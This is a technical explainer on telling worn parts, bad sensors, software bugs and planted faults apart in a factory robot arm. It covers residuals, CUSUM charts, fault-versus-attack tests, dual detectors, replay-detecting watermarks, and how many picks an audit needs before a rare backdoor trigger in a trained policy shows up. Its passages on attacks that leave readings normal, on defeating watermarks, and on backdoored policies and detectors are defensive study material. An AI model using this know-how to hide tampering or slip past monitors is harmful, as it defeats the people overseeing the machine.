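The most obvious check, comparing the commanded joint angle with the encoder reading, can miss a faulty encoder. Suppose the encoder at the base of the arm reads half a degree too high. The controller turns the joint until the reading matches the target, which leaves the joint half a degree short and the hand, 80 centimetres away, about seven millimetres to one side of its intended position.

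A useful residual therefore needs a prediction that doesn't come from the suspect sensor. Suppose the engineers can get the joint's angle from the encoder on the motor (dividing by the gear ratio), from the encoder on the joint, and from a camera above the conveyor. Each pair of measurements gives a residual, and different faults affect different residuals.

| Fault | Motor encoder against joint encoder | Joint encoder against camera | Motor encoder against camera |
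|---|---|---|---|
| Motor encoder has slipped | Abnormal | Normal | Abnormal |
| Joint encoder has slipped | Abnormal | Abnormal | Normal |
| Camera has moved | Normal | Abnormal | Abnormal |
| Worn gears have play | Abnormal | Normal | Abnormal |

In the simplest form of fault isolation, engineers should examine the joint encoder if only its reading differs from the other two. A slipped motor encoder and worn gears produce the same pattern, but engineers can usually tell them apart by watching the joint change direction. The error from worn gears changes sign when the load reverses, while the error from a slipped encoder stays the same.

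The table can identify the component, but not whether someone tampered with it.

These residuals also can't reveal a policy that gives the wrong command, because they show only whether the robot carried out its commands. They can reveal worn gears, bad encoders and commands altered on the way to the motors.

### A bias hidden in the noise

Even a healthy arm has residuals that scatter around zero. Suppose that on each pick the engineers compare where the camera shows the fingers closing with where the encoders place them, and the differences have a standard deviation (σ, the usual measure of scatter) of one millimetre. A common rule is to raise an alarm when a reading is more than 3σ from its expected value, here three millimetres in either direction. If the noise follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), about 27 in 10,000 readings from a healthy arm will set off a false alarm, according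 to course notes from Auburn University. At 2,000 picks a day, that is five or six false alarms.

Now suppose a fault shifts every grasp by half a millimetre to the right. A random error of 2.5σ is now enough to cross the right-hand limit, while it takes 3.5σ to cross the left-hand one. If *Z* is a random number from the standard bell curve, the chance of an alarm at each pick becomes

P(*Z* > 2.5) + P(*Z* < −3.5) ≈ 0.62% + 0.02% = 0.64%.

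The alarm rate has more than doubled, but more than 99% of the shifted grasps still raise no alarm. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter on quality control, gives the average number of readings before an alarm for this rule and for a cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, which combines readings over time:

| Constant shift | Readings until an alarm, 3σ rule | Readings until an alarm, CUSUM |
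|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 370 | 465 |
| 0.5σ | 155 | 38 |
| 1σ | 44 | 10 |
| 2σ | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 3σ | 2.0 | 2.6 |

The CUSUM chart keeps a running total, adding each reading's deviation, measured in σ, and subtracting an allowance of half a σ. If the total drops below zero, it resets to zero. A second total does the same for deviations in the other direction, and an alarm goes off when either total passes five. A steady shift reaches that limit much sooner than random scatter, which seldom builds up a total that large. In the factory, the 3σ rule would take nearly two hours on average to catch the half-millimetre shift, while the CUSUM chart would take about 27 minutes, with fewer false alarms. For a shift of 3σ, the 3σ rule is slightly faster, so engineers often run both.

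Averaging works on the same principle and is easier to check by hand. The average of *n* independent readings has a standard deviation of σ/√*n*. With 36 readings that is σ/6, so a bias of half a σ equals three standard deviations of the average. That is exactly the alarm limit, so random scatter would put the average past it about half the time. With 100 readings, which the arm would produce in 72 minutes, the bias equals five standard deviations and the alarm would go off about 98% of the time.

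This works only if the readings are independent. The logs of Brockmann and colleagues contain 500 readings a second, so 36 consecutive readings span about 0.07 seconds, and one vibration could push them all the same way. Applying the 3σ rule to every reading would produce more than one false alarm a second for each signal. Testing each of the 130 signals in those logs just once per pick would still give at least one false alarm in about 30% of picks, if the signals were independent.

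Averaging can't remove errors in the model either. Averaging over a full day of 2,000 picks would lower the alarm limit to about 0.07 millimetres. But an 80-centimetre aluminium arm grows by about 0.09 millimetres when it warms by five degrees Celsius, so if the model ignores temperature, a warm day could set off the alarm. A more sensitive test will also detect more harmless causes like this one.

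An alarm after 100 picks would show that the grasps have shifted, but not why. Over an hour, an encoder slowly losing its calibration would give the same average as one whose calibration somebody had changed. More readings of the same kind would measure the half-millimetre shift more precisely but would not make either explanation more likely.

### The direction of an unexplained push

An anomaly has a direction as well as a size, and the direction can carry information about the cause. Roy and Dey (2023), in *On Distinguishability of Anomalies as Physical Faults or Actuation Cyberattacks*, use it to separate physical faults from attacks on a machine's motor commands. They describe the machine by the equation

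*x*′ = *Ax* + *Bu* + η.

*x* is a list of the quantities that describe the machine at one moment, such as a joint's angle and speed, and *x*′ is how fast they are changing. The matrix *A* describes how the machine moves without any command, *u* is the command, and *B* describes how strongly the command acts on each quantity. The last term, η (eta), is any push the other terms don't account for. It is zero if the machine is healthy and the model is perfect.

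An attacker who adds α to the command changes *Bu* to *B*(*u* + α), so η = *B*α. A physical fault of size *f* acts on the machine through its own matrix *E*, so η = *Ef*. Engineers can work out *E* in advance with a failure mode and effects analysis, a systematic study of how each part can fail and what happens when it does. The range of *B* is the set of all values of η that an altered command could produce, and the range of *E* is the set of all values that the listed faults could produce. The test determines which range η is closer to.

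Nobody can measure η directly, so Roy and Dey estimate it by running a copy of the model alongside the machine and continually correcting the copy towards the measured values. Once the copy follows the machine closely, the correction must be supplying the push that the model lacks, so they smooth the correction and use it as their estimate of η.

The distance from η to each range is the length of what remains after subtracting the closest point in that range:

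*d*_B = ‖η − *B*(*B*ᵀ*B*)⁻¹*B*ᵀη‖

*d*_E = ‖η − *E*(*E*ᵀ*E*)⁻¹*E*ᵀη‖

The metric is *M* = *d*_B − *d*_E. If *M* is negative, η is closer to the attacks, and if *M* is positive, η is closer to the faults. If *M* is zero, the test is inconclusive.

In the example, the machine has two quantities. An altered command changes mainly the first, with effect *B* = (3, 2), and the fault changes mainly the second, with effect *E* = (2, 5). The range of each effect is a straight line through zero. The distance from a point (*a*, *b*) to the line through zero and (*c*, *d*) is |*ad* − *bc*| / √(*c*² + *d*²).

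An attack of size one gives η = (3, 2), which lies on *B*'s line, so *d*_B = 0. Its distance from *E*'s line is |3 × 5 − 2 × 2| / √(2² + 5²) = 11/√29 ≈ 2.04, so *M* ≈ −2.04. A fault of size one gives η = (2, 5), which lies on *E*'s line. Its distance from *B*'s line is 11/√13 ≈ 3.05, so *M* ≈ +3.05.

Roy and Dey simulated a slowly growing fault and an attack that drove the machine to a wrong state chosen by the attacker. *M* correctly settled at a positive value for the fault and a negative value for the attack. During the first 0.2 seconds of the fault, before the estimate had settled, *M* was not yet positive, so an engineer who acted immediately could have suspected an attack.

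Two simulated runs can confirm the algebra works, but they give no error rate, and the equations leave out sensor noise. Noise would matter because *M* shrinks with the anomaly. An attack of size 0.01 gives *M* ≈ −0.02, and if the estimate of η is uncertain by more than 0.02, the sign of *M* means little. The threshold problem therefore returns for small anomalies, including the slight faults that an attacker trying to avoid notice would probably choose.

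### When a fault and a false command push the same way

Roy and Dey also consider an attacker who imitates a fault. In a corollary, they state that an attack is indistinguishable from a given fault if the altered command is α = *B*†*Ef*, where *B*† is a generalised inverse of *B*. This is the command whose effect comes closest to that of the fault.

That holds only if the fault's push, *Ef*, lies in the range of *B*. Otherwise, an attacker who controls only the motor commands can't reproduce the fault exactly. In their example, the closest an altered command can come to the unit fault (2, 5) is about (3.69, 2.46), which is 3.05 away. For that closest push, *M* is about −2.51, so their test would correctly report an attack.

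But some ordinary faults act in the same way. Suppose a weakened motor delivers only 80% of the commanded torque. The model predicts a push of *Bu*, the arm receives 0.8*Bu*, and the difference is η = *B*(−0.2*u*). A false command for 20% too little torque gives the same η. The joint moves identically in both cases, so no calculation based on its movement can separate them. *M* would be zero if the engineers had included weak motors in *E*, but if they had forgotten to, *M* would be negative and the test would report an attack.

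This exception is not a rare one. Zhang and colleagues list motors among the parts of a robot arm that fail most often.

Faults missing from the list can also cause false alarms. Suppose an ordinary problem affected only the first quantity in the example, so that η = (1, 0). This point is 0.555 from *B*'s line and 0.928 from *E*'s, which makes *M* about −0.37. The test would report an attack although nobody had touched the commands, because it assigns every cause to one of two lists, even a cause that is on neither.

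The test also assumes that there is only one cause at a time. If the unit attack and the unit fault occurred together, η would be (5, 7) and *M* about +1.01, so the test would report the fault and miss the attack. In the factory, a worn gearbox could hide tampering in this way even if the attacker had not planned it.

Roy and Dey also assume that sensors measure every quantity in *x* and that nobody has falsified the readings. But the arm in the factory probably has no temperature sensor in its gearboxes, and an attacker might have falsified its movement data. The equation is also linear, with fixed matrices, but a robot arm responds differently to the same torque when it is stretched out than when it is folded, so engineers would need different matrices for different poses.

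Even if a robot met all these conditions, the test would only separate pushes that come through the motor command, which it labels "attack," from pushes that come from elsewhere, which it labels "fault." It would report a fault if a contractor loosened a bearing on purpose, and an attack if a bug corrupted commands on their way to the motors. An engineer can use the result to decide whether to check the command path or the mechanics first, but has to establish intent from other evidence.

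### Readings that match normal operation

So far the anomaly has left some trace in the readings. Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo (2012), in *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems*, define the attacks that leave none. Let *y*(*x*₀, *u*, *t*) stand for the readings at time *t* from a machine that started in state *x*₀ while an unknown input *u* acted on it. An attack *u* is undetectable if there are two starting states, *x*₁ and *x*₂, for which

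*y*(*x*₁, *u*, *t*) = *y*(*x*₂, 0, *t*) at every time *t*.

The readings during the attack are the same as those a machine not under attack could have given, perhaps from a slightly different starting position. A better program would not help, because it would receive the same numbers in both cases and would have to give the same answer.

But the limit applies only to a particular set of readings. If untampered sensors measured every quantity in the machine's state, an attack that left the readings normal would have left the machine operating normally too. An attack can therefore do hidden harm only by affecting something that no sensor measures or by falsifying the readings. Adding a measurement that the attacker doesn't control can expose an attack that was undetectable without it. So can other kinds of evidence, such as network records or a worn part, which the definition doesn't cover.

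In their definition, Pasqualetti and colleagues also assume the worst case, an attacker who knows the machine's equations and its exact state at every moment and has unlimited computing power. A real attacker would usually know less about a factory's robot arm, whose friction changes during the day, and might leave a residual by mistake.

What engineers can detect also depends on how they use the readings. A static monitor checks only whether readings from the same instant agree. Pasqualetti and colleagues prove that it can't detect any attack that changes the machine's movement without touching the readings, because the readings still agree. A dynamic monitor also uses a model to check whether each reading could have followed from the earlier ones, which makes an attack much harder to hide. An active monitor adds test signals, which can expose some attacks, such as the replay of old recordings,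 but add nothing against the worst-case attacker.

Identifying the cause takes more information than detecting that something is wrong. Pasqualetti and colleagues call an attack unidentifiable if interference with a different set of inputs or readings, no larger than the set attacked, could have produced the same readings. Their equations represent a component failure and an attack by the same kind of unknown input. The weak motor and the false command are therefore an example of a general problem, in which two causes fit the same data.

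They also prove that some attack on *k* inputs or readings is unidentifiable exactly when some attack on at most 2*k* of them is undetectable. This is because when two causes produce identical readings, the difference between them produces no abnormal reading. For example, if two joint encoders measure the same angle, a false reading from one will show up as a disagreement, but the engineers can't tell which encoder is wrong. With three encoders, they can trust the two that agree, as long as only one is wrong.

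Pasqualetti and colleagues point out that noise can also hide an attack that would show up in noise-free readings, if the attack's effects look like normal scatter. Noise hid the half-millimetre bias in this way until someone averaged enough picks.

### Detectors at both ends

A joint's movement can't show whether the motor is weak or the command is false. The difference is in the command that reaches the motor, which is correct if the motor is merely weak. To tell the two apart, someone has to check the signals at the machine as well as at the controller.

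Xue, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Detection Framework for Faults and Integrity Attacks in Cyber-Physical Control Systems*, put one detector at the controller and another at the machine. The detector at the controller uses the commands sent and a model of the machine to predict the readings that should come back. The detector at the machine uses the machine's own readings and a copy of the controller to predict which command should arrive.

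Each detector combines its residuals into a single number,

*J* = *r*ᵀΣ⁻¹*r*,

where *r* is the list of residuals and Σ describes their normal scatter. With only one residual, *J* is (*r*/σ)², so a 3σ alarm corresponds to *J* = 9.

When a part of the machine fails, its response no longer matches the model, and the controller's detector raises an alarm. But the controller reacts to the unusual readings by its normal rule, so the command that arrives is the one that the copy predicted, and the machine's detector stays quiet. The attacks that Xue and colleagues are most concerned with have the opposite effect. They keep the readings that reach the controller consistent with the commands it sent, so its detector stays quiet, but the commands that reach the machine no longer fit the machine's real readings. The pair of alarms leads to a diagnosis:

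| Alarm at the controller | Alarm at the machine | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | No fault or attack |
| Yes | No | Fault |
| No | Yes | Stealthy attack |
| Yes | Yes | Fault and stealthy attack |

In a simulation of a drone's forward and vertical motion, with noise in the sensors and the movement, a fault alone set off only the controller's detector, and a stealthy attack alone set off only the machine's. When the fault and the attack occurred together, both detectors responded. In a linear model without noise, an attack that only adds false values to the commands and readings provably can't keep both detectors' residuals at zero.

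The one exception in the simulation was a fault that occurred during a replay attack. The attack fed the controller readings from before the fault, so the fault no longer set off the controller's detector. The machine's detector still revealed the attack, but an engineer who investigated only the attack would have missed the broken part.

The scheme would settle the case that Roy and Dey's test can't. A weak motor would set off only the controller's detector, while a false motor command would set off the one at the machine. If the attacker didn't try to hide the false command, it would set off both detectors, because the arm would also respond differently than the controller expected. Under the table, that result would wrongly count as both a fault and an attack, and a technician might replace a healthy motor.

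Taheri, Khorasani and colleagues (2020), in *Cyber Attack and Machine Induced Fault Detection and Isolation Methodologies*, had already proposed a different arrangement, in which a program at each end of the communication link estimates the machine's state and one estimate is subtracted from the other. A faulty sensor or motor affects both estimates equally, so its effect cancels. Tampering with the signals between the two ends affects the estimates differently and leaves a difference. Further detectors at the machine are meant to separate attacks on the motor commands, attacks on the sensor readings, motor faults and sensor faults. Taheri and colleagues assume that the attacker knows every detail of the detectors but leaves some of the communication channels untouched. Their tests were also simulations. They warn that an earlier method of detecting attacks, which varies the control signal,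 can report a fault as an attack.

The theory behind these schemes is still developing. Li, Ding and colleagues (2026) distinguish two residuals in *Analysis, detection and control of secure and safe cyber-physical control systems*. The output residual measures how far the machine departs from its model, and the input residual measures how far the command departs from the controller's rule. They argue that faults and attacks act on different parts of the combined record of commands and readings. An engineer who looks only at the control loop as a whole sees the two effects mixed, because the controller keeps reacting to both. This supports Xue and colleagues' approach but isn't independent confirmation, since Steven Ding and Dong Zhao worked on both papers.

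In all three papers, "attack" means changing signals as they travel between the controller and the machine. A damaged cable that corrupted a command could set off the machine's detector just as an intruder would. A planted fault inside the machine, such as a filed gear tooth, would look like an ordinary fault. After a malicious update to the controller, the detector would raise an alarm if its copy of the controller predated the update, because that copy would predict different commands. A detector with a copy of the updated controller would predict the malicious commands correctly and raise no alarm.

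Commands are also harder to predict when a robot runs a trained policy. To predict a command, the detector at the machine needs the controller's target. Xue and colleagues acknowledge that the target usually isn't available there, so they limit their method to targets that are zero or follow a fixed pattern. The factory's policy, however, sets a new target for every part. For controllers that are hard to model, Xue and colleagues suggest training a neural network to predict the commands, but leave this to future work. A learned detector would also need checking for tampering, because Jean and Kuniyilh (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks on Fault Detection and Localization in Cyber-Physical Systems*, found with simulated power-grid data that a trained fault detector can contain a backdoor.

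The factory's engineers can get part of the benefit without predicting anything if they record each command where the controller sends it and where the motor's electronics receive it, much as Ahsan and colleagues compared one measurement in several places. If the two records differ, the engineers should examine the connection between the controller and the motor's electronics. If the records match and the joint still turns too little, the fault is probably in the motor, its electronics or the gearbox, but the engineers can't tell from the readings whether the part wore out or someone damaged it.

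## Tests that separate a worn part, a bad sensor, a software bug and a planted fault

When the readings fit several causes equally well, the engineers have to change something and see whether the drops change too. They should save the records and the original files first.

### Swapping one thing at a time

In an exchange test, engineers swap one component between a suspect robot and a healthy one and see which robot then fails. The factory has no second arm, so it would have to use another of the same model elsewhere, perhaps at the supplier's workshop, though a spare gripper is easier to get.

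Each test can be short because the arm now drops parts far more often than it used to. In 200 picks, which take about two and a half hours, an arm that drops one part in twenty would drop about ten, while a healthy one would usually drop none or one. If the engineers treat three or more drops as a sign of the fault, they would misjudge a healthy arm about 0.8% of the time and a faulty one about 0.2% of the time.

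| Arrangement | Two drops or fewer | Three drops or more |
|---|---|---|
| Suspect gripper on a healthy robot | The gripper is probably sound, or it fails only in the original surroundings | The fault is in the gripper's fingers, wiring or electronics |
| Known good gripper on the suspect robot | The old gripper or its connector was at fault | The fault is elsewhere in the arm, in the software or in the scene |
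| Older, verified software on the suspect robot | The newer software or its settings contributed | The fault is in the hardware or the scene, or the older software has it too |
| Suspect software on a healthy robot | The software is probably sound, or it fails only in the original surroundings | The fault is in the software |
| Old lamp back over the conveyor | The drops depend on the light | The new lamp alone doesn't explain the drops |

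If the drops stop, the engineers should put the original gripper back and run another 200 picks. Fitting a new gripper also means unplugging and reconnecting a cable, which can accidentally fix a loose connector. If the drops return with the original gripper, that gripper is at fault. If they don't, the connector is the most likely cause.

Two causes can also act together. If the gearbox is slightly worn and the new lamp makes the policy err by a millimetre, either restoring the old lamp or replacing the gearbox may stop the drops. An engineer who tried only one fix and saw the drops stop would miss the other cause.

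People in a hurry tend to change several things at once. *No Fault Found events in maintenance engineering Part 1* (Khan, Phillips and colleagues, 2014) describes aircraft technicians who replace three units because it is quicker than finding the faulty one. The aircraft flies again, but two working units go to the workshop. A factory that replaced the gripper, reinstalled the software and changed the lamp on the same afternoon might fix its robot arm without learning what had been wrong.

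Even a perfect series of swaps shows only where the fault is, not whether someone caused it deliberately. A gripper would drop parts when mounted on either robot, whether its finger pads had been filed down or had worn out through use.

### Reinstalling the fault with the software

A technician who suspects the software will usually reinstall the current version, but this tests only whether the installed copy was damaged, not whether the version itself contains a fault. If last week's update contains the fault, so will the reinstalled copy and any backup made after the update. The drops then continue at the same rate, and the technician wrongly concludes that the software is fine and orders a new gearbox.

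Reinstalling the software can also miss the fault. The calibration values, the policy file and the gripper's own electronics may each need separate treatment, and an installer often keeps the existing settings for convenience. An altered calibration value would then remain, and the fingers would keep closing two millimetres to one side, just as they would with a bumped encoder. At Maroochy, the faults continued after a complete reinstallation because the intruder was sending commands from outside.

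The best version to load is the one that ran before last week, from a copy that nobody could have changed since. The engineers can check the copy against a hash stored elsewhere, but they should calculate its hash on a separate computer, because compromised software could report the value they expect. This version ran for eight months with one drop in 500, which is good evidence that it works under ordinary conditions, although it may contain a backdoor whose trigger had not yet appeared.

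If the drops stop with the old version and return with the new one, the update contributed to them. A bug and a planted fault would both give this result. The engineers can then ask the supplier what changed between the versions, who changed it and why.

If a fault appears when the suspect software runs on a borrowed robot, gearbox wear can't be the cause, because the borrowed gearbox isn't worn. The test could spread malicious software. The borrowed robot should be off the network and behind a fence, and its owner should erase and restore it afterwards.

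### Replaying the inputs

Engineers can also test the software without moving the arm. They feed the camera pictures and encoder readings from 100 drops and 100 good picks to a trusted copy of the policy and controller on another computer, then compare its commands with the ones in the robot's log.

If the log contains an early command to open the fingers, but the trusted copy of the software keeps them closed when given the same inputs, the robot's software probably differs from the copy or something changed the command afterwards. If both give the same early command, the cause is in the inputs or in something they share.

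The main drawback of a replay is that it needs a record of every input the software used, including the verbal instruction, the settings and, for a policy that remembers earlier steps, those steps. Some policies also use random numbers to generate movements, so two healthy copies can give slightly different commands for the same picture. The engineers would have to record the random numbers, or replay each pick many times and see whether the logged command falls within the usual spread. Timing bugs are even harder to reproduce, because the replay computer may process messages in a different order.

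A replay is also reliable only if the trusted copy is clean. If the supplier's original contains a backdoor, the copy gives the same wrong command as the robot, and the software wrongly appears sound. False sensor readings also produce matching commands, because correct software responds to them in the same way on both computers.

### Measuring the arm from outside

A dial gauge, which measures how far a surface pushes a small plunger, is a cheap sensor with no connection to the robot's software. The engineers fix it to the conveyor frame and send the hand to the same point twenty times, ten from the left and ten from the right. If the readings fall into two groups, one for each direction, the joint has backlash, which is free play between worn gear teeth. The same error in every reading points to a slipped encoder or a wrong calibration value.

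The farther a joint is from the fingers, the less play it needs to shift them by a given distance, which helps an engineer decide which joint to suspect. A shift of two millimetres takes about 0.14 degrees of play in a joint 80 centimetres from the fingers, but about 0.76 degrees in a wrist joint 15 centimetres away. The engineer can measure the play with the power off by holding one side of the joint still, gently rocking the other and reading the gauge.

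To check for friction, engineers warm up the arm, turn each joint slowly at a constant speed and compare the motor current with an earlier record from the same arm. Without an earlier record, they have to use the manufacturer's figures, which allow for differences between individual arms. Small changes may not show, as Zhou and colleagues found on a wrist joint.

These measurements might stop production for a day, and opening a gearbox takes longer. The gauge measures the arm in only one position, and a fault may appear only in another. Inspection also shows the damage more clearly than how it happened. Tool marks on a gear tooth would be hard to explain innocently, but wear from deliberate overloading would look like ordinary wear.

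### A small secret movement

The gauge checks a few positions while the arm is out of production. Physical watermarking checks, during normal work, whether the sensor readings are live. It is meant to detect replay attacks, which feed the controller old recordings of normal readings. *Co-Design of Watermarking and Robust Control for Security in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022) explains that the controller adds a small random signal to its commands and checks whether the machine responds to it as expected from its dynamics. The idea is associated with Yilin Mo and Bruno Sinopoli, who wrote *Secure control against replay attacks* (2009). *Physical Watermarking for Replay Attack Detection in Continuous-time Systems* (2021) cites that paper and includes a quadrotor drone as an example.

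In a simplified case, let *w*ₖ be the random amount added to command number *k*, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of σ_w. Let *r*ₖ be the difference between the reading and what the controller would expect without the addition. If the joint follows the addition fully, *r*ₖ is *w*ₖ plus sensor noise with a standard deviation of σ_n. The controller multiplies the two and averages over *n* readings:

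*C* = (*w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*r*ₙ) / *n*.

*C* is close to σ_w² when the readings are live and close to zero when they are a recording, because a recording contains the response to old additions, which are unrelated to the new ones. Random scatter in *C* has a standard deviation of about σ_wσ_n/√*n*, so the live value is about √*n* × σ_w/σ_n standard deviations above zero. If the additions are a tenth of the noise, 3,600 readings put the live value six standard deviations above zero, which makes the two cases very hard to confuse. At 500 readings a second this would take about seven seconds, or longer in practice because neighbouring readings are not independent.

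Doubling the size of the additions would cut the number of readings to a quarter, but it would also shake the arm more. *Delay-Induced Watermarking for Detection of Replay Attacks in Linear Systems* (2024) evaluates a watermark by both its detection rate and how much it worsens control. *An Online Approach to Physical Watermark Design* (Liu, Mo and colleagues, 2019) gives a method that learns the best balance while the machine runs. Its proofs cover linear systems that don't change over time. A robot arm is a harder case because its dynamics change as it swings from folded to outstretched.

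*Learning-based Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Khojasteh, Khina and colleagues, 2018) points out that such watermarks protect a system only if the attacker can't see the control signals.

In the factory, a missing response would mean that the position readings are not live. The cause could still be innocent, such as a stuck encoder, but a stuck encoder repeats one value, while a recording shows believable movement. A normal response would rule out little, because an encoder that has slipped on its mount still follows every small movement, only from the wrong starting point, and a backdoored policy can control an arm whose sensors all work.

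### When the workshop finds nothing

Sometimes a suspect part works perfectly when someone tests it, which aircraft engineers call "no fault found". Khan and colleagues report that most avionics engineers put the rate for any given system at 30% to 50%. Hardeman reports in FlightGlobal that British Airways told a meeting in September 1995 that it had found no fault in 38% of the electronic units it removed for apparent defects, at a cost of £34 million a year. Thai Airways gave a rate above 50%. The airline figures are old, the range of 30% to 50% is an estimate, and none of the figures comes from robots, but they do show that suspect parts often pass workshop tests even when skilled people do the testing.

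Workshops may find no fault in a part that failed in use, partly because they can't reproduce the conditions of the failure. In *A research study of no fault found in the Royal Air Force* (Hockley and Lacey, 2017), more than 70 maintenance staff from seven aircraft fleets described ground tests that lacked the vibration, temperature and altitude of flight. When one workshop used an environmental chamber, it found problems that normal testing had missed.

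A gripper that failed on the robot may work normally on a bench for any of three reasons, and the technician can't tell from the bench test which one applies. A loose connector may hold as long as nobody swings the arm. Khan and colleagues think loose connections probably account for most of the published cases of this kind in electronics. The fault may also have come from a rare software state that disappeared when the technician switched the controller off. Or the policy may have a backdoor, and the bench may lack the lamp, object or instruction that triggers it.

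To tell the possible causes apart, the engineers should restore the original conditions one by one. They can shake and warm the gripper while watching its signals, which would expose many bad connections. They can leave the controller running for as many days as it had run before the drops began. Then they can return the robot to its original place, with the same lamp, parts and instructions, and repeat the same sequence of jobs. If the drops return only in the original scene, a fault in the policy becomes more likely, but the engineers would still have to find out whether someone planted it.

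Records of earlier repairs can also help. Hockley and Lacey describe "rogue units", parts that keep failing in service although every workshop passes them. One repair facility found them by recording how often each part came in and how many hours it had worked between visits. Carroll, in *Component No Fault Found*, also recommends tracking parts by serial number. A gripper that causes drops on every robot it is fitted to is itself faulty, but if one robot has drops with every gripper, the fault is in that robot or its surroundings.

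Maintenance records are often incomplete. Some of the maintenance staff were reluctant to admit that they had found nothing, so they wrote phrases such as "tested satis" or replaced a part to show that they had done something. Spare parts were scarce, and staff sometimes replaced whichever part they had in stock. In a log like this, a planted fault that comes and goes would look like a series of successful repairs.

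### How many picks it takes to see a change

The exchange tests can be short because the drop rate rose 25-fold. A saboteur who added one drop in every hundred picks would be much harder to catch, especially if the robot already dropped parts often.

Suppose engineers want to compare a failure rate *p*₁ before some change with a rate *p*₂ after it. They accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed, and they want an 80% chance (the test's power) of noticing a real change. The number of rollouts they need in each group is approximately

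*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)².

The 1.96 comes from the 5% false-alarm limit and the 0.84 from the 80% power. For a rise from 5% to 6%, the sum in brackets is 0.0475 + 0.0564 and the divisor is 0.0001, which gives about 8,200 rollouts before the change and the same number after it. The factory's arm makes that many picks in four days, but a laboratory that has to reset the scene by hand would need months.

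Many trained policies fail more often than one time in twenty. *RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested five VLA models on real robots in September and October 2026. Each model was fine-tuned, or trained further, on 100 demonstrations of each task and then tested in 25 trials per task. The best result on a Franka research arm came from π0.5, built by the company Physical Intelligence, which had no part in the tests. It succeeded in 84.0% of trials across five tasks, from 68% for closing a laptop to 100% for putting a mug on a coaster. On a two-armed robot it succeeded in 93.6%. Without training for the particular task, no system, including three general AI models such as GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in more than 13% of trials in any category of task.

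These rates depend heavily on the tasks. In *RoboDojo* (2026), a benchmark with 18 difficult real-world tasks such as inserting a charger, π0.5 was again the best policy and also had 100 demonstrations per task, but it succeeded in only 12.8% of 180 trials. Human experts who operated the same robots by remote control succeeded every time. *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026) reports a 45% success rate for the model it introduces on a third set of real-robot tasks.

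An 84% success rate means a 16% failure rate, which gives the following figures:

| Failure rate before | Failure rate after | Rollouts needed in each group | Time at 2,000 picks a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% (the arm's old rate) | 1.2% | 1,100 | Half a day |
| 5% (its current rate) | 6% | 8,200 | 4 days |
| 16% (π0.5 on the Franka arm) | 17% | 21,600 | 11 days |
| 16% | 19.2% | 2,200 | 1 day |

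Detecting one extra drop per hundred picks takes about twenty times as many rollouts on the robot that fails 16% of the time as on the arm at its old failure rate. At the 16% rate, each group would need more than eight times the 2,500 trials that Nguyen and colleagues planned for all their fine-tuned tests, which covered five models and 20 tasks. With the 125 trials that π0.5 had on the Franka arm, the failure rate would have to rise from 16% to about 31% for engineers to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase.

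The increase of one fifth in the last row of the table, from 16% to 19.2%, is easier to detect than the same proportional increase from 5% to 6%, because it adds more failures. A robot's unreliability therefore makes a fixed number of extra drops hard to detect, but not a fault that makes every kind of failure proportionally more common.

The calculation assumes that picks are independent and that nothing else changes between the groups. Over eleven days the parts, the temperature and the light would probably change a little, and any of them could move the failure rate by a percentage point. More picks would not solve that, but the engineers could alternate between the two software versions every hour so that both run under the same conditions.

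A short monitoring window has too few cycles to detect a small rise in failures reliably. *ROBOGATE* (2026) recommends a warning when the success rate over the last 100 cycles falls by 5%. If that means five percentage points, an arm that normally drops 5% of parts would trigger the warning at ten drops in 100. This would happen by chance in about 2.8% of non-overlapping windows, and in about 7.8% if the true drop rate had risen to 6%. The warning would catch a broken gripper within hours, but a single alarm would be weak evidence of a one-point rise.

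Engineers can often detect a fault with fewer trials by counting each type of failure separately. Nguyen and colleagues recorded how far each attempt got, and found that policies trained on the same demonstrations failed at different stages. When closing a laptop, π0.5 nearly shut the lid in all 25 trials but finished the task in only 17, while another model, G0.5, touched the lid every time but failed to get it halfway down in 24. Suppose that early releases make up one percentage point of the factory arm's 5% drop rate, and a planted fault adds another point of them. The total rises from 5% to 6%, but early releases double from 1% to 2%. Detecting that doubling takes about 2,300 picks in each group, compared with 8,200 for the rise in the total. The engineers have to choose the categories before they look at the new data, because if they search through twenty kinds of failure afterwards,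 at least one will probably seem to have increased by chance.

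## Testing a policy that behaves normally almost everywhere

Suppose the supplier offers the factory a newly trained policy to replace the one on its arm. In a demonstration, the arm makes 1,000 picks and drops two parts, the same rate as before the trouble began. The factory hires an auditor to decide whether to accept the policy, and the auditor has to work out how much those 1,000 picks prove.

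The 1,000 picks are good evidence about ordinary drops, because a policy that dropped more than about 0.6% of parts would rarely do so well. But a backdoor's trigger may not have appeared in any of those picks, so they are poor evidence about whether the policy has one.

### How many picks it takes to meet a rare condition

Suppose a trigger appears in a fraction *p* of picks. The chance that a single pick doesn't include it is 1 − *p*. If the picks are independent, the chance that all *n* of them miss it is

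(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If a trigger appears in one pick in 10,000, the chance that it never appears in 1,000 picks is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90%. In general, if a trigger appears with probability *p* on each pick, the chance that it never appears in *n* picks is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To bring that down to 5%, the auditor needs *n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) picks. Since ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p* when *p* is small, *n* is about 3/*p*, or 30,000 picks in this case.

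The same calculation also works in reverse: if an event has not occurred in *n* trials, the highest rate consistent with that result at 95% confidence is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* reports that the rule's origin is unknown, that the medical literature first discussed it in 1975, and that drug regulators rely on it for side effects that never appeared in a trial. The rule works well for more than about 30 trials. For ten clean rollouts, it gives 30%, a little above the exact figure of 26%.

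| Picks without the event | Time at 2,000 picks a day | Chance of missing a 1-in-10,000 condition | Highest rate still consistent (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 72 minutes | 99% | 1 in 33 |
| 1,000 | Half a day | 90% | 1 in 333 |
| 10,000 | 5 days | 37% | 1 in 3,333 |
| 30,000 | 15 days | 5% | 1 in 10,000 |
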